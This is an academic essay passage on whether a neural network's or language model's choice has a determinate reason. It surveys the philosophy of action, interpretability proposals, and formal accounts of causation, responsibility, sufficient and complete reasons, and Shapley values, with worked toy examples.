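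Noa Latham doubts that there could be such a fact. According to Ferguson, Latham argues that we can't make sense of someone who has several motives for an action but is moved by only one of them. On that view, Ruth acted from both. The objection is persuasive if a motive is by definition something that moves a person, but then one can still ask which of Ruth's reasons were motives. If having a motive only means having a reason to act, Latham's claim conflicts with the seemingly easy-to-understand case of the runner, who wanted to lose weight but ran only to keep a promise.

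The parties disagree about whether one of Ruth's motives for telling the truth can be singled out, but none of them concludes that she told it for no reason. They care about singling one out because they want to know whether she deserves moral credit. If her friend merely asked why she had told him the truth, "because I wanted to, and because I thought I should" would be a complete answer, and a determinate one if both motives in fact moved her.

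### Reasons without hidden causes

Most philosophers of action accept some version of Davidson's view that reasons cause actions. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing an earlier consensus that reasons could not be causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal view dominant. The encyclopedia also describes philosophers who hold that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it make sense to her, without citing a cause. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, raises a different objection, that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see how an agent's own reasons help to explain her action, and offers another account.

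A non-causal theorist can deal with the runner by looking at more of his life. He never weighs himself, he eats what he likes, and he stays at home whenever his friend is away, so his promise makes better sense of the run than his wish to lose weight does. But Ruth's two motives might make equally good sense of everything she did before, during and after the conversation. The theorist then cannot appeal to a hidden process to show that only one of them made her honest. The theorist can say that Ruth acted for both reasons, or that there is nothing more to know, but would also have to say that when two motives fit a person's life equally well, the person cannot be mistaken about which one moved her. In that case, Davidson's poisoner might not be mistaken about his motive either.

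A related view is that a person has whatever beliefs, desires and reasons the best overall interpretation of her behaviour assigns to her. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this view to Davidson's later work on radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts from facts about how someone behaves and works out what she believes, wants and means. Davidson gave rationality a central role, so a good interpretation should fit the person's behaviour and make her attitudes rationally coherent. Daniel Dennett developed a similar approach, which he called the *intentional stance*. As Egan describes it, Dennett treats beliefs and desires as abstractions from patterns in behaviour, not as inner states that cause it.

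If the best interpretation of a person fixes their reasons, then when two interpretations tie for best, there is no fact about the matters on which they differ. Neither description of the nine-input unit, as a counter of merits or as a counter of shortcomings, would then be more correct than the other. The system would still have a determinate reason where the tied interpretations agree. For example, if colour is not among the nine features, both imply that the flat's colour had nothing to do with the decision.

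The number of ties depends on what an interpreter may look at. The philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including what happens inside the person's head, so two people could behave alike and still have different reasons. Combining Davidson's two projects also breaks some ties, because we could use interpretation to identify which reasons Ruth had and causal facts to identify which of them moved her.

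Egan gives a reason to think that people care about more than behaviour. She describes a robot that acts exactly as a typical human would, but only because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. Its behaviour would be easy to predict from beliefs and desires, but Egan argues that these would not be the robot's own, since they would not be what made it act. She compares the robot to a person who kills under a hypnotist's control, whom she thinks a court would not convict of murder. The robot is a good counterexample to the claim that behaviour is all that matters. But it doesn't show that when two descriptions fit a system's behaviour equally well, looking inside will always settle which is right, because both may also fit its inner workings equally well.

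### What people assume about the inner machinery

Egan and Bogdan both deny that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires involves any claim about how the mind is built. Egan holds that people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour but have no shared view of what those causes are made of. She points to research on children, who by six or seven can competently explain what others do by what they believe and want. There is no evidence that these children think a belief must have its own separate part of the mind. Adults largely agree about who believes what, although they disagree about what beliefs are or have never considered it.

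In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan imagines someone predicting that David will not step onto the beach because he believes the sand is hot. She may simply be extrapolating from her own experience. David could be an adult who speaks another language, a small child or a chimpanzee, and she could still attribute the same belief to him. Bogdan accepts that the prediction works only if some causal relations link David's inner states to his actions. But the causal roles people assign to beliefs may not match the actual causal paths in David's head.

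Martin Davies made the most developed case on the other side. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can draw the same inference about Elmer. According to Davies, we ordinarily attribute both inferences to the person's grasp of the concept *bachelor*, which implies that the same inner state is involved in both. Distributed networks typically have no such state. Smolensky acknowledged that in these networks the pattern for coffee in a cup is similar but not identical to the pattern for coffee in a jar. Davies concluded that a being with that kind of network for a mind would not have beliefs.

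Egan replies that ordinary people may well think of grasping a concept as one capacity but have no opinion about the mechanism. The demand for a single inner state comes from a theory that compares the mind to a conventional computer. This seems right as an answer to Davies. Otherwise, discovering that the brain's pattern for coffee varies slightly with the container would show that nobody has ever believed anything about coffee.

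A more modest reply is that people can say nothing about how reasons bring about actions and still assume that, on a given occasion, some reasons do so and others don't. Similarly, a driver who says that her car stopped because it ran out of petrol needn't know how an engine works, but her claim is false if the car is electric. When people wonder whether Alice went to her office for the e-mail or to see her assistant, they assume that the two possibilities differ somehow. If nothing about Alice, at any level of description, distinguished them, the question would have no answer, whatever people believe about how her mind works. Egan accepts that ordinary psychology rules out some designs, since it would be false of remote-controlled robots.

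Bogdan could reply that "because" does not refer to an actual path from a belief to an action. But he would then have to explain how a runner who runs to lose weight differs from one who runs to keep a promise, and if they behave the same way, it is not clear what he could say. So ordinary reason-giving requires some difference within a network between the considerations that operated and those that were merely available. It does not require each consideration to have its own component, and the difference may be spread over any number of units.

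### Two ways to look for a language model's reasons

There are two recent proposals about where to look for this difference. David Chalmers wants researchers to infer a system's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms. His long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system would take a full description of an AI system's computations and relevant facts about its environment, then list the AI system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers doesn't insist that AI systems have minds, and he proposes a broader notion of attitude on which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature.

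One extension, *reason logging*, bears directly on which reason was operative. The log would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a "substantial role" in forming it. Suppose a tenant asks a language model for a flat that is cheap and close to her office. The model recommends one that is both, and either quality would have been enough. If its judgements about price and distance both helped to form the recommendation, the log would contain two links, and the model would have recommended the flat for both reasons. If only the judgement about price did, the log would contain one link, even though distance would also have been enough. Building such a log would require a theory of which computational facts amount to which attitudes. Chalmers says that no complete theory exists, and he expects the work to take decades.

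Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that interpretability cannot rely on a model's internals alone. Researchers often train a small separate network, called a probe, to detect some property from a model's internal activity. A probe that seems to detect what the model takes to be true might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two usually coincide. It might also fail to distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. Philosophers distinguish the two partly by how they vary, since belief follows the evidence and stays fairly stable across situations, while acceptance shifts with what is at stake.

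Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe a model's behaviour in many settings, varying its training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it may use, and the earlier conversation. They ask for *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They cite work by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the topic, their stated views often changed, and their choices changed too. A model's reason in one conversation may therefore not be its reason in the next, and Friedman and Duede warn against assuming that behaviour in one context will carry over to another.

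Friedman and Duede don't discuss how to tell which of several reasons operated, but their method suggests an answer. To test whether the model recommended the flat for its price, a researcher would raise the price, move the office, change what the tenant says she cares about, and see when the recommendation changes. A reason would count as operative if the claim that it was operative passed severe tests of this kind. The model still recommends this flat if either the price rises or the commute gets longer, but not if both happen. A model in which both judgements contributed would behave this way, but so would one in which one judgement contributed and the other was only a backup. If the two models also behaved alike in every other setting, no test of behaviour would distinguish them. Friedman and Duede might not regret this, since they think researchers can answer many urgent questions about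 a model's safety without deciding what its mental states are.

A true explanation using "because" would be different for each of the two models, so someone who asks Davidson's question needs to tell them apart. She needs the evidence about the process that Chalmers proposes to collect, but she also needs to use behaviour to interpret it. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers who studied a network trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they classified its internal states by whose turn it was instead of by colour. Similarly, a link that a researcher labels "price" might represent the judgement that the flat is good value. To find out, she would have to vary the price and that judgement separately.

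Even with correct labels, a link may not show that a consideration was a reason. In one experiment that Friedman and Duede discuss, Anthropic's language model Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and had apparently settled on "hat" as its last word, but the rejected word "cat" still influenced what it wrote. They compare this to a person who chooses a plan partly because it keeps a second plan open. The second plan affects what she does, but she isn't trying to carry it out. Chalmers's phrase "substantial role" also doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be. In the equal-weights case, seven features each supply one seventh of the sum. A log of contributions of at least a tenth would list seven reasons for approving the flat, while a log with a threshold of a fifth would list none.

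## Overdetermination: when no single factor was needed

A factor passes the *but-for test*, which Clark applied to beliefs, if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test therefore avoids the question of how large a contribution has to be. In the equal-weights case, the flat has seven features and the unit requires five, so removing any one leaves a sum of 6 and the unit still approves. In the strong-and-weak case, removing the strong feature lowers the sum from 9 to 5, and removing a weak one lowers it to 8. Either total is enough for approval. No feature passes the test in either network.

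The same thing happens in elections. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, imagine that Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so no vote passes the but-for test. If Mr B had won 6–5, each of his six votes would have passed. It would be strange to conclude that a narrow victory has causes but a landslide has none. Chockler and Halpern observe that people call the cause of a landslide "diffuse", which still means that it has a cause. If the but-for test were the right account of reasons, the approval of the flat would have no reason, so it matters whether a better test exists.

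### Two stones and one bottle

Two factors can combine in several ways, and the but-for test does not distinguish all of them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the lightning and the match are *joint causes*, and each passes the test. If either alone would have started the fire, the fire is overdetermined and neither passes.

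Chockler and Halpern take a second, harder example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she had not thrown. Yet Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. This is preemption, like Stich's case of Clouseau and his two beliefs. If the two stones had struck together, this would have been *symmetric overdetermination*, with no reason to call one thrower the cause rather than the other. The but-for test gives the same result in both cases, because either throw alone would have been enough to break the bottle.

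Two networks can make the same recommendations through different internal steps. Suppose two hypothetical networks recommend flats to a tenant who wants somewhere cheap or close to her office. Each has a hidden unit for price and a hidden unit for distance, and recommends a flat if at least one of them fires. In the first network, each hidden unit responds only to its own input. In the second, the price unit also has a negative connection to the distance unit, which stops the distance unit from firing whenever the flat is cheap. Both networks recommend exactly the flats that are cheap, near or both. If a flat is both cheap and near, both hidden units fire in the first network, but only the price unit fires in the second.

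So the second network recommended the flat for its price, with distance as a backup, and we can tell this just by examining its hidden units. The equal-weights and strong-and-weak cases are pure overdetermination, because all the features enter a single sum together, with no such hidden difference between them.

### Repairing the test

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A short circuit alone is not enough to burn a house down, but a short circuit together with nearby flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler is enough. Without the short circuit, the other two conditions would not be sufficient. The whole set is not necessary, because the house could have burned in some other way.

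In both cases, every feature of the flat is an INUS condition of its approval. With equal weights, each of the seven features belongs to a set of five that guarantees approval, and the other four would not be enough without it. In the strong-and-weak case, the strong feature needs one weak feature to guarantee approval, and a weak feature needs either the strong one or the other four weak ones. But Billy's throw is also an INUS condition of the bottle's breaking, so this test does not distinguish it from Suzy's. Mackie further required that no other sufficient condition be present on the occasion. Taken strictly, this requirement rules out both throws and every feature of both flats.

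Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, proposed a definition that can distinguish the two throwers. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for calculating each variable's value from the others. The equations also give the result of intervening on any variable.

Roughly, in Chockler and Halpern's version, a factor is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the factor passes a more permissive but-for test. The tester divides the variables into those on the path from the factor to the outcome and those off it, and may give the off-path variables values they did not have. With those values set, changing the factor must change the outcome. Keeping the factor as it was must preserve the outcome, even if the tester also returns any of the on-path variables to their actual values. Finally, a cause must have no unnecessary parts, so "Suzy threw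 and sneezed" is not a cause.

In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children are causes. The outcome depends on Suzy's throw if we suppose that Billy did not throw, and on Billy's if we suppose that Suzy did not. A better model adds two variables for whether each stone hit the bottle, and Billy's stone can hit only if Suzy's does not. Suzy's throw is still a cause in this model. If we suppose that she did not throw, the outcome again depends on Billy's throw. But "Billy's stone hits" is on the path from his throw to the broken bottle, and its actual value was "no". If we restore that value, the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw, so his throw is not a cause. By the same reasoning, distance is not a cause of the recommendation in the network whose price unit silences its distance unit.

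Whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on the causal model. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents the world rather than about the word "cause". Researchers often know every connection in a neural network, which leaves less to argue about, but they still have to decide which variables to include. If a causal model of the second flat-recommending network leaves out the hidden units, distance becomes a cause of the recommendation.

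On this definition, each of the seven features in the equal-weights case is a cause. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) reach a different result in *What caused what?* because they allow each outcome only one cause, which may consist of several factors acting together. If a fire needs both lightning and a match, the pair is its cause, but if either would have been enough, the cause is one or the other, and which one is undetermined.

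They prove a theorem about threshold units with equal inputs that applies to the flat. It implies that the cause of the approval is a set of exactly five of the seven features present. There are 21 such sets, and because the inputs are equal, nothing singles out one of them. Yet they also hold that each of the seven features had the approval as its effect. On their account, then, each feature definitely had an effect, but there is no settled fact about which features made up the cause.

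This theorem is the clearest formal statement of the idea that a network's choice can lack a determinate reason, but it depends heavily on the rule that an outcome has only one cause. Albantakis and colleagues adopt the rule to avoid counting several causes for one outcome. People don't follow this rule when they ordinarily give reasons, since a woman can leave her job because of the pay and because of the commute. The theorem therefore does not prove that the approval had no determinate reasons. It is a problem for anyone who insists that just one set of five was *the* reason, because it would then be true that some set of five was the cause, although no one could correctly name the set.

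### How close each factor came to being needed

If all the voters for Mr B are causes of his victory, a vote in an 11–0 landslide is as much a cause as a vote in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility* to distinguish these cases. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the factor. In the 6–5 election nothing else has to change, so each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before the outcome depends on a given vote, so the degree is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

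In the equal-weights case, two of the seven features must be removed before the remaining five are all critical, so each feature has a degree of 1/3. In the strong-and-weak case, removing one weak feature makes the strong one critical, because the sum is then 8 and would fall to 4 without it. Removing the strong feature makes each weak one critical, because the sum is then 5. So every feature, strong or weak, has a degree of 1/2.

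These numbers measure how near each factor came to being needed. They are not shares of credit, which would add up to 1, since the seven thirds add up to more than 2 and the six halves add up to 3. They are useful to engineers because, as Chockler and Halpern note, a system can tolerate faults if no component has a high degree of responsibility for its output. Each feature of the equal-weights flat has a degree of 1/3, so the flat would still be approved if it lost any two.

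Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. That is hard to believe in the strong-and-weak case, where one feature has four times the weight of any other but receives the same degree. The formula depends only on the size of the smallest change that makes a factor critical, not on how many such changes there are. Losing any one of the five weak features would make the strong feature critical, but the only single loss that would make a given weak feature critical is that of the strong one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has a similar example, in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players receive a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper instead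 proposes a numerical share that takes every responsible group into account.

Preemption causes a different problem, because the degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. In the better model of the stone-throwing, Suzy's degree is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit. That means imagining that Suzy does not throw and that Billy throws but misses despite his perfect aim. If we exclude that case as unreasonable, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. The same choice arises for the network whose price unit silences its distance unit. For a flat that is near but expensive, the distance unit stays silent only if a researcher forces it to. Whether we allow that intervention affects the price's degree of responsibility, but either way the price was a cause and the distance was not.

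Equal numbers can also come from ignorance. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew. The equal tenths would disappear if someone inspected the rifles, but the equal thirds for the flat would not, because they already take account of everything there is to know about the unit.

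### Sufficient, necessary and complete reasons

A list of causes with a number beside each doesn't show how they worked together. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use logic to describe this. They treat a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, as a rule that takes yes-or-no features and returns a yes-or-no decision. One of their example classifiers admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have good grades, work experience, or a previous application.

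The classifier admits Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have good grades. A sufficient reason for the decision is a set of his features that guarantees it, whatever his other features are. The set includes no feature that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. The decision has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience.

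Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience, so those first two facts are the only sufficient reason for admitting her. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason. They would say that the classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has good grades, but they would not say that it admitted Greg because of either of his two sets.

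For Greg, they give the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or": he passed the exam, and he either had applied before or had work experience. They call a sufficient reason "a reason" and the complete reason "the reason".

In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) define a necessary reason as a minimal set of actual features whose change can reverse the decision. (In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth had used the term for a decision's only sufficient reason.) Greg's pass in the exam is a necessary reason by itself, since the classifier would have rejected him without it. His earlier application and his work experience together form another, because losing both would have reversed the decision but losing only one would not. When features are yes-or-no, a necessary reason with one member is exactly a but-for cause.

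The word "can" matters when a feature has more than two values. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant with a medium grade average who failed the essay and the interview and had a low score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Her grade average and her essay together are one necessary reason for her rejection. If she had passed the essay, the classifier would have accepted her with a high average but still rejected her with a low one.

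Looking at sets of features can reveal what the but-for test misses. Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob failed the exam but is admitted because he has good grades, is male and comes from a rich hometown. He would still have been admitted if only his sex or only his hometown had been different, so neither feature passes the but-for test. But both of his sufficient reasons include one of these two features, and changing both would lead to rejection. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could reverse it. By this definition, Bob's admission is determinately biased, even though nobody can say whether his sex or his hometown got him in.

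### The two small networks worked out

All of these notions apply directly to the two standing examples.

| | Equal-weights case | Strong-and-weak case |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | None | None |
| Sufficient reasons | 21 sets of five features | 6 sets: the strong feature with any one weak feature, or all five weak features |
| Necessary reasons | 35 sets of three features | The same 6 sets |
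| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 for each feature | 1/2 for each feature |
| Complete reason | At least five of these seven features | The strong feature and at least one weak feature, or all five weak features |

In the equal-weights case, any five of the flat's seven features guarantee approval on their own, and there are 21 such sets of five. Reversing the decision requires removing three features, which leaves four, and there are 35 such sets of three. The two features that the flat lacks appear in none of these sets.

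In the strong-and-weak case, the strong feature and any one weak feature sum to exactly 5, which gives five sufficient reasons. The five weak features together also sum to 5, which gives a sixth. The necessary reasons are the same six sets, because removing the strong feature and one weak feature leaves a sum of 4, as does removing all five weak features. The strong feature appears in five of the six sufficient reasons and each weak feature in only two, but the degree of responsibility does not reflect this difference.

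A choice with several contributors need not be overdetermined. In the example of the two condos, light, quiet and floor area added 20, 15 and 12 points to condo A's lead, and the other two attributes subtracted 18 and 14. Suppose that A must win outright, and that the only change we consider to any attribute is making the two condos equal on it. Light and quiet together add 35 points, and the two attributes that count against A subtract at most 32, so A wins even without its advantage in floor area. No other pair is enough, because the next best, light and floor area, adds only 32 and could only tie. The choice therefore has one sufficient reason, and by Darwiche and Hirth's strict standard, the model picked A because it was brighter and quieter.

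This result depends on which alternatives we consider. If floor area could also have counted against A by 12 points, light and quiet would no longer guarantee a win, and the only sufficient reason would be all three attributes in A's favour together.

### One complete reason and many sufficient ones

A decision has only one complete reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that all ways of writing it are logically equivalent, and that anyone who has it can recover every sufficient reason from it. So "What was the complete reason for approving the flat?" has a determinate answer, but "Which five features were the sufficient reason?" has 21 equally good ones. Someone who asks the second question wrongly assumes that there is only one sufficient reason, and looking more closely at the unit would not narrow the 21 to one.

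Any collection of rival answers becomes a single answer if we join them with "or", so uniqueness alone is trivial to achieve. The complete reason also settles whether a classifier decided two cases for the same reason. Darwiche and Ji prove that a case satisfies the complete reason exactly when the features it shares with the original case would justify the decision by themselves. Suppose the approved flat has features 1 to 7. A second flat with features 3 to 9 shares five of them, which is enough, so it satisfies the first flat's complete reason. A third flat with features 5 to 9 is also approved, but it shares only three, which is not enough. On this account, the unit approved the first and third flats for different reasons.

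It is also true that the unit approved all three flats for one reason, which is that each had enough merits. Halpern's point about models applies here, because if we add a variable for whether a flat has at least five merits, "it had at least five merits" passes the but-for test and the overdetermination disappears. The two answers are compatible, since one describes which of the flat's features would have been enough and the other describes the property those features jointly gave it. But anyone who calls the complete reason determinate should add that it is determinate for a given choice of features.

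Overdetermination also depends on which cases are possible. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) describes a company that uses a classifier to choose which graduates to interview, based on whether they took courses in logic, probability, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. One graduate took all four. If every combination of courses is possible, there are two sufficient reasons for interviewing her: logic with knowledge representation, and probability with knowledge representation. But the university requires every student to take logic or probability. Once Gorji and Rubin exclude the impossible combinations, knowledge representation is the only sufficient reason, so the decision is no longer overdetermined, even though the classifier is the same.

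The same can happen with the flats. If every flat on the market with the strong feature also had at least one of the weak ones, the strong feature would be a sufficient reason by itself, and the six sufficient reasons would become two. For a trained network, it may be unclear which inputs count as possible. A researcher might include every input the network could receive, only those it received in training, or those it is likely to receive in use, and each choice could give a different complete reason. The complete reason is unique once the set of possible inputs is fixed, but none of these choices is obviously wrong, so some uncertainty remains about which set to use.

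A more serious limitation is that this logic covers only inputs and outputs. Gorji and Rubin observe that it applies to a classifier's decisions regardless of how the classifier was built. The two flat-recommending networks make the same decisions, so they have the same complete reason for recommending a flat that is cheap and near, namely that it is cheap or near. Yet in one of them the price produced the recommendation and the distance was only a backup. Davidson wanted to capture this difference between having a reason and acting on it, and no formula about inputs can express it. A complete reason specifies which facts about the flat would have been enough, but a researcher has to examine the hidden units to learn which of them operated.

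In the equal-weights case, each of the seven features adds 1 to the same sum, and no hidden process favours any five of them. The answer depends on what people want to know, since all seven features operated but any five were enough. Both answers are determinate, and no further fact makes one feature or one set of five the reason.

### Can a long formula be a reason?

One objection to calling such a formula a reason is that people act on considerations, such as the quiet of a flat, and do not act on a disjunction of 21 sets. A person given the formula may also be unable to understand or use it.

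The objection is weak when the weights are equal. A tenant might well take a flat because it has enough of what she wanted, and "at least five of these seven" is a more exact way of saying that. A complete reason can be easy to understand even when there are many sufficient reasons. If a flat had 41 equally weighted features and needed any 21 of them, it would have about 269 billion sufficient reasons, but the complete reason would still fit in one short sentence because the features are interchangeable. If the 41 weights were all different, there might be no summary much simpler than the weights themselves, and the objection would be much stronger.

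It also conflates the requirements for a reason with those for an explanation. A consideration can make a system choose as it did even if no one can state it briefly, just as the causes of a storm need not fit into a sentence. But an explanation for a human reader must be short enough to follow. A formula that fails as an explanation might still correctly describe which features were enough to produce the choice.

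Darwiche and Hirth treat the complete reason as a formula that a program can query, so people can use it without reading it all. The program can work out which features were individually necessary and whether the decision was biased. The formula can also support statements about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a second admissions classifier also accepts applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown. It would admit a version of Susan from such a town even if she had bad grades, because she passed the exam. For a person who wants to change a decision, the necessary reasons are more useful, since each one lists features whose change could reverse it.

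Another response is to give people only the shortest sufficient reason. This is a sensible way to choose what to tell someone, but a reason's length is not evidence about whether it operated. In the strong-and-weak case, choosing the shortest discards the set of five weak features and leaves five pairs, each containing the strong feature. "It had the strong feature and at least one other" is a good short explanation, but the five weak features would also have guaranteed approval, and we dropped them only because they take longer to list. In the equal-weights case, all 21 sufficient reasons are the same length, so choosing the shortest does not narrow them down.

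Finding the shortest reason can also take a lot of computation. Darwiche and Ji report that even for a single decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of questions, deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given length exists is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. However, they give an algorithm that appeared quite efficient in their tests. Finding all the shortest necessary reasons is easier, and their method for doing so stays fast for decision trees.

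*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies random forests, which make decisions by a majority vote of many decision trees. Even checking whether a given set of features guarantees a forest's decision is computationally hard in general, so the paper proposes a substitute, the *majoritary reason*. This is a set of features that guarantees the votes of more than half the trees and would lose that guarantee if any feature were removed. A simple procedure finds one quickly by starting with all the features of the case, trying to drop each in turn, and keeping only those whose removal would break the guarantee.

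A drawback of majoritary reasons is that they can include features the decision did not need. In an example from Audemard and colleagues, three trees vote on whether an orchid belongs to the genus *Cattleya*. One plant has fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and a sympodial growth habit. Its fragrance and growth habit are together a sufficient reason for the forest to classify it as a *Cattleya*. But the majoritary reasons all have three features, and one of them adds the number of leaves to these two. Without the number of leaves, a majority would still vote yes, but not always the same two trees. Adding it ensures that the same two trees vote yes in every case. In principle, majoritary reasons can be much longer than sufficient ones. In their experiments, however, majoritary reasons were generally slightly shorter, and the shortest majoritary reasons were typically much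 shorter than any other kind of reason.

A majoritary reason is therefore a compromise between describing the forest accurately and being practical to compute and read. It still guarantees the decision, but it sometimes includes irrelevant features.

Darwiche and Hirth show how to compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the classifier, however many sufficient reasons there are, provided that someone has first expressed the classifier as a logical circuit of a suitable form. They cite work that expresses certain classes of neural network as such circuits. Testing for causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense is harder in general. Chockler and Halpern report that deciding whether one factor is a cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values.

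A sufficient reason must guarantee the choice whatever the other features are, which is a problem for language models because a prompt can contain almost anything. Faster computers would not remove this problem. Suppose a researcher wants a sufficient reason for a model's choice of condo A and lets every other part of the prompt vary. One variation adds an instruction to pick condo B. If the model would obey it, the brightness and quiet of condo A do not guarantee that choice, and a sufficient reason would have to include the absence of any such instruction. To get a useful answer, the researcher has to hold most of the prompt fixed and vary only the attributes of the two condos, within some range. Her result may be exact, but it will be a sufficient reason for choosing A in that setting, and a different range could give a different one.

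## Dividing the credit among factors

A person who knows every sufficient reason for a decision may still ask which factor mattered most. When a woman says that she left her job mainly because of the pay, she means that the pay mattered more than the other factors that played a part, such as the commute. Similarly, if hundreds of features contributed to a network's choice, we might call the one with the largest share the main reason. But this works only if there is a fact about how large each share was.

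### When effects add

Shares are easiest to define when a model computes a weighted sum of its features. Each feature then contributes its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value in a *baseline*, the reference input we compare the case with. The points in the condo example assume a baseline in which the two condos are equal on every attribute. Once we choose that baseline, the shares are fixed. Light adds 20 points whether we count it first or last, and the five contributions sum to A's lead of 15.

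A different baseline gives different contributions. Suppose the condos this agent picks typically beat their rivals by 8 points on light, 2 on quiet and 5 on floor area, and we ask what set A apart from a typical winner. Light now contributes 12 points instead of 20, quiet 13 instead of 15, and floor area 7 instead of 12. Quiet has replaced light as the main reason, although the model and the condos are the same. A given change to A, such as making it slightly brighter, still changes its score by the same number of points whatever the baseline.

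Even when a network's score is a plain sum, its decision usually isn't. In the strong-and-weak case, the strong feature always adds 4 points to the score, but its effect on the decision depends on the weak features. If none is present, the unit rejects the flat with or without the strong feature. If between one and four are present, the strong feature turns a rejection into an approval. If all five are present, the unit approves the flat anyway. Factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of another.

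### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought it meaningless to divide credit among factors that interact. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), he imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. Suppose instead that one man only mixes mortar while his partner does all the laying. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would then be an absurd way to work out how much each man had contributed. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his environment.

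Lewontin distinguished dividing credit among causes from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. A doctor may be able to find out whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes acting with the patient's environment. Similarly, a researcher who examines the hidden units of a network that recommends flats can discover that price produced a recommendation and distance was only a backup. But if two factors both operated and interacted, Lewontin's argument implies that they have no separate shares for further examination to reveal.

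The philosopher Elliott Sober developed this point in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). If causes don't combine additively, there may be no fact about how much each contributed to an event, even though each made a difference to it.

Suppose a network's output is x1 × x2 and the inputs are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. If x1 had been 0, the output would have been 0, so x1 seems to account for all 6. The same is true of x2. But the two contributions would then sum to 12, twice the output.

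Scientists often avoid this difficulty by asking about a population instead of a single case. They ask how much of the variation in height across many people goes with variation in genes, and how much with variation in environment. Lewontin objected that this is a different question and that its answer depends on the population. He described two genotypes that do equally well on average across all temperatures, although one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, a statistical analysis would show a strong effect of genotype and almost no interaction. For the product network, the answer likewise depends on which inputs it receives. The network computes its output for (2, 3) in the same way whatever the other inputs are, but all the variation in its output comes from x1 if x2 is always 3, and from x2 if x1 is always 2.

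Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complained that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. The examples may therefore be poor guides for research on genes and environments. But the complaint doesn't help anyone divide up the product, where the factors are two numbers and we know the whole rule that combines them.

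Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that add. If the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, the population no longer matters, and the statistical analysis does describe how the causes work.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its features. They start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. They repeat this for every possible order. A feature's *Shapley value* is the average change in the output when that feature is switched.

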